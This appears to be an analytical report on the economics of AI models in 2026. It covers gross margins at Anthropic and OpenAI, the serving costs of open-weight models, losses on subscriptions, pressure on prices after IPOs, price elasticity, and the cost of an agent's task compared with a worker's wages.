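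This is a harder test than the one GPT-5 failed. Sevilla and colleagues asked whether a model could repay its own development, whereas Anthropic's current models nearly paid for the development of their successors, which usually costs more. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic was in a worse position than OpenAI, losing $2.1 billion on revenue of $1.2 billion. Its spending on computing power fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Research costs that far exceed a small company's revenue can be manageable once revenue has grown 14-fold, as Anthropic's did between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

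Nearly breaking even over nine months does not guarantee that Anthropic will make a profit later, especially as it has committed to about $895 billion of computing power and infrastructure over the next two decades. Between 5% and 7% of its recent revenue also came from customers who broke its rules. Armstrong writes that most of them were rival laboratories using Claude's answers to train their own models, and that Anthropic cut them off in August and September. This revenue exceeds the entire operating loss. Even so, mid-2026 prices were close to the full cost of the business at that time, and far above the cost of serving.

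### Open-weight models as an independent test

A company's accounts don't show whether its suppliers undercharge it. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If Microsoft supplied computing power below cost, OpenAI's margins would make its business look healthier than it is. Open-weight models offer a check on serving costs, because anyone can run one and measure the cost of the hardware.

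DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of several such models, published its own figures in March 2025 in *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview*. Over 24 hours, it served its V3 and R1 models on an average of about 1,814 Nvidia H800 chips, which cost $87,072 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. The models processed 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. At R1's list prices of 14 cents per million tokens for cached input, 55 cents for fresh input and $2.19 for output, these tokens would have brought in $562,027.

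DeepSeek described this as a profit of 545%, measured against cost. As a gross margin it is

(562,027 − 87,072) / 562,027 = 85%

The real margin was much lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, DeepSeek discounted its prices at night, and people who used its website or app paid nothing. But the list price was more than six times the serving cost, measured as rent for the chips. OpenAI's comparable model at the time, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, 27 times as much as R1. o1 would have had to be extraordinarily expensive to run for OpenAI to lose money serving it at that price.

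The figures come from DeepSeek and cover a single day, but in other estimates for newer models, prices also exceed serving costs. Kimi K2.6 sold for roughly $4 per million output tokens when Epoch AI compared it with GPT-5.5, against the serving cost of 31 cents calculated earlier from market rents. If the chips sat idle three quarters of the time, the cost would rise to $1.24, still less than a third of the price.

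A similar calculation for agents uses the median request in SemiAnalysis' AgentX benchmark. With 95% of the input coming from the cache, Claude Opus 5.5's list prices average 45 cents per million tokens for that request. Serving DeepSeek V4 Pro on such sessions cost as little as 3.7 cents per million tokens on the same kind of servers. Anthropic would lose money serving Opus 5.5 at list price only if it cost more than 12 times that much to serve.

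That comparison assumes a provider that owns its chips and keeps them busy. A provider that rented them at August's market rate would pay about 3.6 times as much per hour, and if it also left them idle half the time, the cost would reach about 27 cents. Anthropic would then lose money on Opus 5.5 if the model cost more than 1.7 times as much to serve as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, so the comparison cannot rule out a loss under these pessimistic assumptions, though a loss would require all of them to hold at once.

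The prices that hosts charge for open-weight models are less reliable evidence of the serving cost than the measurements of hardware, which don't depend on what anyone chooses to charge. Hosts paid nothing for training, and customers can switch between them easily, so competition should push their prices towards the serving cost. If several hosts keep selling a model for $1 per million tokens, that suggests it costs less than $1 to serve. But many hosts are start-ups that can use investors' money to sell at a loss and win customers, just as a model developer can. Some of their prices look like promotions, such as October's cut to GLM 5.3 Flash, which ended too soon to reflect a change in the cost of hardware. A host may also lower its cost by running the model at reduced precision, which makes the model slightly worse.

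Neither kind of evidence includes the cost of research. DeepSeek's 85% figure leaves out what it cost to create V3 and R1, and a host that downloads a model relies on someone else having paid to develop it.

### Flat subscriptions

The largest claims of subsidy, such as the $14,000 worth of tokens from a $200 plan, concern subscriptions. When SemiAnalysis repeated its test of these plans in the autumn, Parekh reports, Anthropic's $200 plan bought about $2,485 worth of Claude Fable 5.1 before the subscriber reached that model's limit, which is half of the plan's total allowance. OpenAI's $200 plan bought about $2,897 worth of GPT-6 Astra. The gap between the companies was much wider for their mid-priced models, with subscribers getting about five times as much value from Opus 5.5 as from GPT-6.1 Sol.

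These values are calculated from list prices, which can change even when the provider's spending on a subscriber does not. OpenAI halved the price of cached input between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol but kept the token limits in its plans the same. The list-price value of a plan with room for a hundred of the 100-step example tasks a month therefore fell from $275 to $173, although the subscriber could do exactly as much work. If list price were treated as cost, OpenAI would appear to have reduced its subsidy by more than a third.

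If Anthropic's margin on list prices is 80%, a subscriber who uses up the $2,485 costs Anthropic $497 to serve, about two and a half times her fee. To break even on her, Anthropic would need a margin of 92%, higher than any of the estimates. Heavy users of these plans therefore almost certainly pay less than they cost to serve, while light users may pay several times what they cost.

SemiAnalysis also estimated how subscriptions affect Anthropic as a whole. They bring in about 10% of its revenue but can take up more than 40% of the computing power it uses for inference. If c is the total serving cost as a share of revenue, and subscriptions account for exactly 40% of it, the margins on the two parts of the business are

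metered margin = 1 − 0.6c / 0.9

subscription margin = 1 − 0.4c / 0.1

Subscriptions as a group lose money on serving whenever c is above 25%. The table applies the formulas to the range of margins for Anthropic, starting with the extreme assumption that its entire computing bill was spent on serving customers.

| Assumption | Overall margin | Metered tokens | Subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computing power in the third quarter was for serving | 42% | 61% | −133% |
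| All computing power in the second quarter was for serving | 52% | 68% | −92% |
| SemiAnalysis' estimate of the inference margin | 70% | 80% | −20% |
| The 85% figure, read as a margin on serving | 85% | 90% | 40% |

The split between subscriptions and metered use is a rough estimate by outsiders, and the formulas charge the cost of free users to the metered business, which understates its margin. Even so, metered tokens sell for at least two and a half times their serving cost in every row. Subscriptions lose money in every row but the last, and metered customers' payments more than cover the loss.

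A company that runs a computer-use agent at scale normally pays metered rates, but an employee who tries an agent on her own $200 plan may get tokens for less than they cost to serve. If her employer budgets for a thousand agents based on what she paid, it will underestimate the bill by a factor of 12 or more at list prices, even though no token price has risen.

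## What happens to prices when providers need a profit

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI may follow in 2027. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is waiting for a $1 trillion valuation. Pessimists expect providers to raise prices to earn profits for public shareholders.

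### The case for higher prices

Both companies have arranged enormous amounts of computing power in advance. The first public version of Anthropic's prospectus showed commitments of about $800 billion, Parekh wrote in October. By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of this is due after 2030, but $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months from October 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, so if its sales stopped growing, the payments due in those 12 months alone would exceed its revenue.

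Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it owes. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic must pay much of its computing bill whether or not it uses the capacity. At the end of June, it had about $10.8 billion in contracted services still to deliver, less than a sixth of what it owes over the coming year.

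OpenAI's plans are on a similar scale. In February it told investors that it would spend around $600 billion on computing by 2030. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a July presentation that put computing and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Both figures are projections rather than signed commitments, and the second may cover more than the first. OpenAI also expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in over those years, even if its annual revenue rises from about $36 billion to $350 billion.

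In *An Eye on OpenAI*, a PitchBook analysis, Rolfes (2026) calculates that OpenAI needs a 54% gross margin to break even at its current size, or 42% if revenue reaches $100 billion. Its 2025 margin, including free users, was 33%. Rolfes also estimates that OpenAI would need about $80 a month from each paying subscriber, four times the price of its $20 plan.

The companies that build the data centres need a return too. In *AI's Affordability Crisis*, Rosenthal cites a Financial Times calculation covering Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. It found that only Amazon would earn a positive return on its AI investment between 2025 and 2030, even if the data centres cost nothing to run. If these companies charge AI laboratories more, the laboratories will have to find the extra money. Futurism quotes a Gartner analyst's estimate that the AI industry needs nearly $2 trillion in annual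 revenue by 2029 to pay for the data centres.

Axios also cites the "millennial lifestyle subsidy" as a precedent, referring to the years when venture capital paid for part of every Uber ride and DoorDash delivery, before prices had to cover costs.

### Why the ride-hailing precedent is a poor fit

A ride across town takes as much of a driver's time as it did ten years ago, and drivers won't accept a pay cut every year. Uber therefore had to close most of the gap between fares and costs by charging riders more or paying drivers less. An AI provider can also wait for its costs to fall. If the cost of serving a token falls by a third and the price stays the same, the provider's margin widens without customers noticing.

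Uber also had better protection from rivals than model providers do. Riders prefer the app with the most drivers, and drivers prefer the app with the most riders, so a newcomer struggles to attract either. A model works equally well for each customer however many others use it. Developers who buy through a marketplace such as OpenRouter can switch to a rival's model in minutes by changing the model name in their code.

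Testing a new model takes time. TinyFish's *what gets built at half price*, a newsletter from a company that sells web agents, argues that developers who make a discounted model their default keep it at full price, because they seldom rebuild a working system when token prices change. This is plausible for small operators. But if the cost of a task rises from $1 to $2, an operator running 10,000 tasks a month pays an extra $10,000 a month, which would cover a lot of testing.

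The commitments are also a weaker argument for higher prices than they first appear. Unlike Uber, which pays drivers only for rides that people take, Anthropic has to pay for its chips even if nobody uses them. A provider with idle chips therefore gains from selling tokens at almost any price. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may have to cut token prices, and Kahn reports that it already offers discounts to businesses that sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Large commitments push prices up if customers want more tokens than the chips can produce, and down if they want fewer.

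### How far prices would have to move

The definition of gross margin gives the price change that a provider needs to reach a higher margin:

new price / old price = (new serving cost / old serving cost) × (1 − old margin) / (1 − new margin)

Suppose a million tokens sell for $3 and cost $2 to serve, a margin of 33%. To reach 70% at the same serving cost, the provider has to charge $6.67, or 2.2 times as much. If the serving cost falls threefold, to 67 cents, the provider reaches a 70% margin at a price of $2.22. The customer pays 26% less than the original $3, and the provider keeps $1.56 per million tokens instead of $1.

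If serving costs fall at Gartner's forecast rate of about 37% a year, a provider could raise its margin from 33% to 70% in roughly 21 months without changing its prices. Costs would take a little under two and a half years to fall by two-thirds. A provider that needs the higher margin sooner has to raise prices or find the money elsewhere.

The result depends heavily on the starting margin. The table shows the new price as a multiple of the old one.

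| Starting point | Target margin | Same serving cost | Serving cost falls threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in 2025, with free users: 33% | 54%, break-even according to Rolfes | 1.46 | 0.49 |
| OpenAI in 2025, with free users: 33% | 70% | 2.23 | 0.74 |
| OpenAI in 2025, paying users only: 66% | 70% | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Anthropic in the first half of 2026: 85% | 70% | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The last row uses Kahn's figure of $2.4 billion for the cost of the tokens that Anthropic served to customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. This gives a gross margin of 85%, the same as Palazzolo reported. By this measure, Anthropic could halve its prices and still have a margin of 70%.

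But that would leave much less money for research. On tokens that now sell for a dollar, Anthropic would keep 35 cents after serving costs instead of 85, so it would have to sell 2.4 times as many tokens to keep the same amount. Even so, the 4% increase that would have brought Anthropic to break-even in the first nine months of 2026 is far smaller than the doubling or tripling that some pessimists expect.

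OpenAI has further to go to become profitable, but much of its low margin comes from free users, and it can earn money from them through advertising. ChatGPT began showing advertisements on 9 February 2026. Rolfes reports that OpenAI projects $2.5 billion of advertising revenue for the year, more than half of what it spent on serving free users in 2025. Rolfes doubts that advertising can help OpenAI break even sooner unless serving costs also fall. Still, advertising revenue reduces how much OpenAI needs to earn from the businesses that buy its tokens.

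### What providers have done so far

Google has made the most visible price increases. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists the following changes, in US dollars per million tokens. The last column applies them to the 100-step example task.

| Model | Date | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | 1 December 2026 | $2 to $4 | $0.10 to $0.20 | $10 to $20 | $1.73 to $3.45 |
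| Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash | 1 January 2027 | $0.75 to $1.50 | $0.075 to $0.15 | $3.75 to $7.50 | $1.03 to $2.06 |

In November, this task cost as much on Carbon as on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, but in December it costs as much as on Claude Opus 5.5. Faisal (2026), in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*, notes that the new rates exactly match those of Opus 5.5, which suggests that Google considered its rival's prices as well as its own costs when setting them.

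These prices rose because a discount ended. Google announced Carbon's full price together with the introductory one, and developers had access to the lower rate for only three weeks. Google Cloud gave the discount as a credit for half of each customer's spending. An operator who read the price list could have budgeted for $4 and $20 from the start. An unexpected rise in an established price would be much better evidence that providers can no longer sustain their current prices.

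Such price rises have been small. Since July 2026, Google Cloud has charged 10% more for its established Gemini 3 and later models when customers choose where their requests are processed. From 12 January 2027, it will also charge $3.75 per million tokens to store text on Gemini 4 Neon. If this charge replaces the $3 rate for fresh input, as Anthropic's storage charge does, the example task will cost about $2.74 instead of $2.59.

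Providers can also raise prices by replacing a cheap model with a more expensive one. When Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, it cost three times as much per token as its predecessor, according to Live in the Future's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Costs 3× More Per Token* (2026). Google lists input at $1.50 for 3.5 Flash, up from 50 cents for Gemini 3 Flash. After its discount ends, the newer 3.8 Flash will also cost $1.50 for input, but its output will cost $7.50, compared with $9 for 3.5 Flash.

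Anthropic, by contrast, cancelled a planned price increase for Claude Sonnet 5. The price was due to rise on 1 September from $2 for input and $10 for output to $3 and $15, according to oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）* (2026), a Japanese log of official price changes. Three weeks before that date, Anthropic made the launch price permanent instead. In October it halved the price of cached input on Sonnet 5.5, a cut that does not appear in price records covering only fresh input and output.

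Recent pricing decisions fit poorly with the theory that share listings drive prices up. Anthropic cancelled its price increase about three months before its listing, when higher revenue would have looked good to investors. Google, which doubled its prices, has been public for two decades and makes large profits from advertising. But Anthropic has had public shareholders for only about two weeks, so their influence on its prices has yet to show.

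Changes in billing have raised customers' costs more than changes in list prices have. In April, Zitron reported, based on leaked Microsoft documents, that the weekly cost of running GitHub Copilot, the company's coding assistant, had nearly doubled since January. Microsoft planned to pause new individual subscriptions, tighten usage limits and eventually bill customers by the token. By June, Rosenthal writes in *AI's Affordability Crisis*, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI had all moved customers to token billing.

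This ends a subsidy, because heavy subscribers can cost more to serve than they pay. But it only moves them to the metered price that most businesses already pay for agents, so it gives little evidence of whether that price will rise.

Subscription limits have also moved in both directions, and companies that had to ration usage in the spring were competing for heavy users again by the autumn. In June, Google stopped offering Gemini CLI, its command-line coding tool, through its subscriptions and free plan. In September, OpenAI said it would reduce the usage included in its $200 plan. A month later, according to oaoage, OpenAI dropped that reduction and doubled the allowances for agent work and coding in its $100 and $500 plans. The next day, Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to its $200 plan but kept the weekly one.

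### What holds prices down

Ramp's corporate spending data are the best evidence of how freely Anthropic can set its prices. Roytburg reports that throughout 2026, businesses paid Anthropic nearly twice as much per token as they paid OpenAI. Anthropic's average has stayed at or above roughly 90 cents per million tokens since June, while OpenAI's fell by 38% between the start of August and early September. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power" but that OpenAI is reducing that power by winning customers with lower prices.

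The gap may partly reflect the choice of models, since OpenAI sells its small Luna models for much less than its flagship. But Anthropic cancelled a planned price increase for Sonnet 5, which it would have had little reason to do if its customers could not switch to another provider.

Large customers also react to their bills. The top 1% of spenders in Ramp's data account for about 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, and they cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Dan Davies, an economics writer whom Rosenthal quotes, doubts that AI companies can keep their pricing power for long. Their business customers watch prices closely, their fixed costs are large, and the biggest company stands to gain the most, so each company is tempted to cut prices to win market share.

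Open-weight models limit prices even though only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp's platform pay for open-weight or Chinese models. Competition between hosts pushes the price of open-weight models towards the cost of serving them, which limits what other providers can charge for work of the same quality. OpenAI evidently takes this competition seriously. After it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told investors that Luna was cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models.

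Google and Meta add to the downward pressure on prices because advertising pays for their AI work. They can sell tokens or give models away at a loss for longer than a company that depends on investors. They may not accept losses indefinitely, since their shareholders also expect a return on the data centres. Google's recent price increases show that a rich company doesn't always choose to undercut its rivals.

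### What could allow prices to rise

A shortage of chips is probably the most immediate risk. It would affect Anthropic, OpenAI and the hosts of open-weight models at the same time, so customers could not escape it by switching. Anthropic's cautious planning makes a shortage more likely. EconoTimes reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company plans its computing power around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. If Anthropic ordered only enough for that scenario, demand would exceed its capacity in about nine cases out of ten. It would then have to turn customers away, rent expensive chips at short notice or charge more.

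Prices could also rise if OpenAI or some of the smaller laboratories lost investor funding and shut down, because the remaining companies would have less reason to cut prices. Companies could still run the open-weight models they had already downloaded, which would keep older levels of capability cheap. But someone has to pay to train new open-weight models, and without them the gap between free models and the best paid ones would widen.

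Restrictions on Chinese models would have a similar effect. DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen, all from Chinese companies, are among the strongest open-weight models. Roytburg describes a price war among Chinese developers that also lowers prices elsewhere. If American businesses could not use these models, few would have to change suppliers, but OpenAI would no longer need to keep Luna's price below theirs.

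One company could develop a computer-use model that completes long tasks reliably while its rivals' models still fail most of them. Agents still fail most of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, which leaves plenty of room for such a lead. No other model could do the work, so a customer who needed those tasks done would compare the price with an employee's wages. But the steep early price falls that Roodman and Bye measured suggest that the company's price premium might last months rather than years.

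### Charging for finished work

Friar wants to charge business customers for completed work. Competition keeps pulling the price of metered tokens towards the cost of serving them, but a provider that charges for each finished task can set its fee according to what the task is worth to the customer, which depends mainly on the cost of having a person do it.

Suppose a company pays $10 in wages for each expense claim an employee files. An agent uses $1 of metered tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time, so each correct claim costs the company $2 in tokens. Serving those two attempts costs the provider $1. If the provider instead charges $6 for each correct claim, the company still saves $4 and the provider keeps $5. If serving costs then fall by half, competition could bring the metered price down to $1 per correct claim. But the employee's time still costs $10, so lower serving costs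 alone give the provider no reason to charge less than $6.

In return for the higher price, the company no longer pays for failed attempts, and the provider has a strong reason to reduce unnecessary steps because it now pays for them. But the two sides have to agree on what counts as a correct claim, and somebody has to check. StateAct's automatic checker approved most of the imperfect results it received, so a customer would be unwise to let the provider's own software determine when a fee is due.

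The $6 fee also depends on the company having no cheaper alternative. A rival with an equally good agent could charge $3, and the company could run its own agent on metered tokens for $2 per correct claim plus the cost of the harness and checking. Only a provider whose agent succeeds where others fail could keep its fee close to the cost of the employee's time.

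## Whether cheaper tokens have made tasks cheaper

Token prices have dropped more than 90% since 2023, but spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, according to a Silicon Data index reported by Fortune (2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, calls this the Jevons paradox, after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. He attributes the increase in spending to companies running more agents and automating more work as tokens get cheaper.

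A company's bill has three factors:

bill = tasks run × tokens per task × price per token

A rise in either of the first two can cancel a fall in the third. Whether that weakens the case for agents depends on what the company gets for the extra tokens.

Suppose filing an expense claim costs $1 in tokens and the price per token halves. If a new model's longer reasoning doubles the number of tokens used without making the filing more accurate, the claim still costs $1 and the company gains nothing. If the agent instead uses the extra tokens on a job that would take an employee twice as long, each dollar replaces twice as much of the employee's time.

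Customers also move to stronger models. A model that costs $1.80 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs $2 per correct claim, the same as one that costs $1 and succeeds half the time. But it leaves one wrong claim in ten for someone to find, instead of one in two. Finally, the company's bill may rise because cheaper tokens make new tasks worth paying for, such as checking every hotel receipt against the original booking.

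Only the first of these cases, using more tokens for the same result, counts against agents, and it does happen. *The tokenmaxxing hangover*, a newsletter article on corporate AI spending, cites research from Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon in which the model with the lower list price cost more to use in nearly a third of comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more across the tasks. At those prices, it must have used about seven times as many tokens. The article attributes the extra tokens to longer reasoning.

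### Ord's argument

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that longer reasoning explains most of the recent progress. Developers now train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This can improve a model's answers at a given length, and also teaches the model to make good use of much longer reasoning. Ord separated the two effects by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier version of Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, then read off the score it would have reached at the older model's token count.

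| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest reasoning used 30 times as many tokens. Unlike training costs, that expense recurs with every answer. The comparison covers one pair of models from one company, and Ord concedes that his straight trend line exaggerates the 92%, since scores cannot exceed 100%. He expects the pattern to continue. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) concludes that reinforcement learning improves answers of a fixed length too slowly to drive progress, so more of it will have to come from spending more on each answer.

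Ord turned to agents in December 2025, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models and estimates the length of software task, in human engineer's time, at which a model fails half of its attempts. He divided the model's cost for a task by the time an engineer would need, which gave an hourly rate comparable with a wage. He put an engineer's rate at $120 an hour. Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour on the tasks that suited it best and $13 an hour near its limit. For OpenAI's o3, the equivalent figures were $40 and $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much.

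Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. If that continues, new models will reach each level of ability at a cost few customers can justify. Ord called his evidence moderate. The chart he used covered few models. METR had also apparently estimated the OpenAI costs from the prices of the older o1, so those estimates may be several times too high.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disputes the conclusion while using much the same measure. An agent that spends $10 on a one-hour task and $80 on an eight-hour task is as competitive with a person on the longer task as on the shorter one. On this view, a rise in cost is a concern only if it is a rise as a fraction of the human cost, and a new model that does better work at the same low fraction is an improvement.

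### Denain's reply

In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain accepts much of Ord's argument, including that harder tasks often need more steps and that the customer pays for those steps each time. But Ord's hourly rates came from models that were the best available when they launched, so the rates could not show how quickly the same work becomes cheaper afterwards.

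Denain's example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini on its high reasoning setting needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 on its low setting needed about 5 million. The total cost fell about threefold even though the price per token almost tripled. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that longer reasoning will cancel out the savings from cheaper tokens.

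A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year. Denain puts the general trend "very roughly" at 5- to 10-fold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found the same range for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. It also found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models, which supports Ord.

Denain imagines an AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. At the fastest rate of decline in his range, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At the slowest rate, it would cost $2,000 after two years. He also gives reasons why the decline might be slower than this. Below some size, a model may be too small to work well as a general agent, however it is trained. Small models trained on the answers of larger ones also seem more brittle, and they do unusually well on benchmarks,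 so measurements based on benchmarks would overstate the decline.

He is also sceptical of Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more computing power to match the gain from 100 times more inference. Ord based the estimate on two published OpenAI charts that have no numbers on their horizontal axes. Better training methods could change the result.

The two positions are compatible. Ord writes that customers would have to wait for the cost of a new capability to come down, and Denain's rate suggests how long. At its limit, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time, or $700 for each hour of successful work, nearly six times the engineer's rate. If costs fall 5-fold a year, the agent would match the engineer's rate after about 13 months, or nine months if they fall 10-fold. But if they fall by only 37% to 57% a year, as Zhu found for the price per token of the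 cheapest sufficiently capable models, the wait would be two to four years. A business that needs an agent for work that only the newest models can do should budget at Ord's prices, while one with a job that last year's best model could already handle can expect costs closer to Denain's.

### How customers respond to lower prices

Price elasticity measures how strongly use responds to price. For small changes, it is the percentage rise in use for each 1% fall in price. For large ones, economists commonly use logarithms:

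elasticity = ln(new use / old use) / ln(old price / new price)

If the price halves and use doubles, the elasticity is 1 and spending stays the same. If use quadruples, the elasticity is 2 and spending doubles. If use rises by only 41%, the elasticity is 0.5 and spending falls by 29%.

The most detailed figures for 2026 come from OpenRouter's analysis of its own sales. EconoTimes reports that between early January and mid-November, OpenRouter's average price fell 83%, while paid token use grew 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold. That gives an elasticity of a little over 2 for the whole period, but OpenRouter's quarterly measure dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth. The monthly figures in EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) are consistent with the fourth-quarter figure. From October to November, use rose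 79%, the average price fell 39%, and spending grew 8%, after growing 40% the month before.

An elasticity near 1 is bad for providers, because they have to serve the extra tokens for no extra revenue. Suppose a provider sells a million tokens for $4 that cost $2 to serve. It halves the price, and customers buy twice as many. Revenue is still $4, but serving two million tokens costs $4, so gross profit falls from $2 to zero. If the serving cost per token also halves, the provider still makes only $2, despite selling twice as much. Anthropic and OpenAI have made enormous computing commitments that they cannot meet unless revenue grows.

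These elasticities probably overstate the effect of price, because they are calculated as if falling prices caused all the growth in use. If use would have doubled anyway, and halving the price doubles it again, the formula gives an elasticity of 2 when the true value is 1. The fall from 5.5 to 1.2 may therefore partly reflect slower growth from other sources, such as newly popular agents.

A temporary discount comes closer to isolating the effect of price. From 27 July to 14 August 2026, OpenRouter's customers paid half price for GPT-5.6 Luna and the mid-tier GPT-5.6 Terra. On 30 July, OpenAI also cut the list prices, which brought the total reductions to 90% for Luna and 60% for Terra. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily use during the discount with daily use in the weeks before. The last two columns are calculated from the discounts that applied from 30 July.

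| Model | Price | Tokens used | Customers' spending | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% lower | 13.8-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.1 |
| Terra | 60% lower | 5.6-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.9 |
| Sol | unchanged | 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold | – |

Use of Sol barely changed until its own discount on 17 August, then jumped too. But about three quarters of the market share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models, so some customers were switching suppliers rather than finding new work for AI. The elasticity for all models together must be lower than for Terra or Luna alone.

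OpenRouter's sample is large but unusual. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) puts its users at more than five million developers. The 2026 figures exclude subscriptions, direct purchases, resellers and customers who bring their own access keys. Kedrosky describes the users as developers and others eager to be at the frontier, but most of their tokens come from cheap models. *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) found that roughly 80% of the volume went to models priced below $1 per million input tokens, and only 3.3% to those priced at $5 or more.

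Anthropic sells most of its tokens elsewhere, and Tunguz points out that its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. After Claude Opus 4.5 lowered the cost per task in November 2025, quarterly sales growth rose from 48% to 132%. He infers from this an elasticity well above 1. But Opus 4.5 was also a better model than its predecessor, so the lower cost cannot account for all of the increase.

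### Company budgets

Uber spent its entire 2026 token budget in the first four months of the year, largely on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, according to *The tokenmaxxing hangover*. The overspend does not show whether the extra tokens produced extra work, and Uber's chief operating officer said the cost was harder to justify without a direct link between token use and useful new features. Uber had celebrated heavy users on internal leaderboards, but from June it capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month for each coding agent, according to Northwood Systems' *AI Token Economics*.

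Other companies had encouraged the same habit, known as "tokenmaxxing". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that an engineer paid $500,000 a year should use $250,000 worth of tokens. Roytburg reports that by the summer Amazon and Meta had scrapped their leaderboards and Microsoft had cancelled Claude Code subscriptions. The top 1% of spenders among Ramp's customers were paying about $7,200 per employee per month, roughly a third of Huang's target. At Opus 5.5's list prices, $7,200 would buy about 2,100 of the 100-step example tasks, or about 100 per working day, while Uber's cap would buy about 20.

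Companies have become more careful but are still spending on AI. Although the heaviest spenders cut back in August, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that total AI spending by Ramp's customers reached a new peak in October, 1.65% above September, and that spending by the top 1% also rose. Even a budget that grows this slowly buys more tokens each month while prices are falling.

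### From coding to work on the screen

Most of this evidence comes from programming, and the rest largely from mathematics and science questions. METR's time horizons are based on software tasks, developers dominate OpenRouter, and Uber's spending was mainly on code.

Longer reasoning would raise the cost of a screen agent too, but proportionally less than for a mathematics problem, because part of the agent's cost comes from screenshots and re-reading its history. If the model wrote ten times as much at each of the 100 steps, the example task would cost $8.85 instead of $3.45 on Opus 5.5. If the harness also kept all the extra reasoning in the history, the task would cost about $12.50.

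Demand may grow less for expense claims than it has for programming. Programmers can nearly always find more software to write, test or repair, so cheaper tokens quickly lead to more use. The number of expense claims depends on how often employees travel, and a company will not send them on extra trips just because filing costs less. Once an agent handles all the claims, a further fall in token prices should reduce the bill, unless the company spends the savings on a stronger model or on checks it used to skip. Use could still grow quickly if agents take on other kinds of office work.

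## The cost of a finished task compared with a person's time

An employer who gives a task to an agent pays for the attempt and then for someone to check the result. If the result is wrong, an employee has to do the task after all. Call the cost of the attempt C, the cost of checking R, the cost of the employee's time H, and the agent's success rate p. The average cost per task is then

C + R + (1 − p) × H

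Without the agent, the task costs H. The agent is therefore worth using if

C + R < p × H

In the earlier example, an employee takes 15 minutes to file an expense claim, which costs the employer $10 in wages. An agent's attempt costs $1 in tokens and succeeds half the time, so it saves $5 in wages on average. That leaves $4 for checking, so the employer breaks even if the employee spends six minutes checking each attempt.

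The employer could also rerun the agent after each failure. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a correct claim would take 1/p attempts on average and cost (C + R)/p, which is less than H under the same condition.

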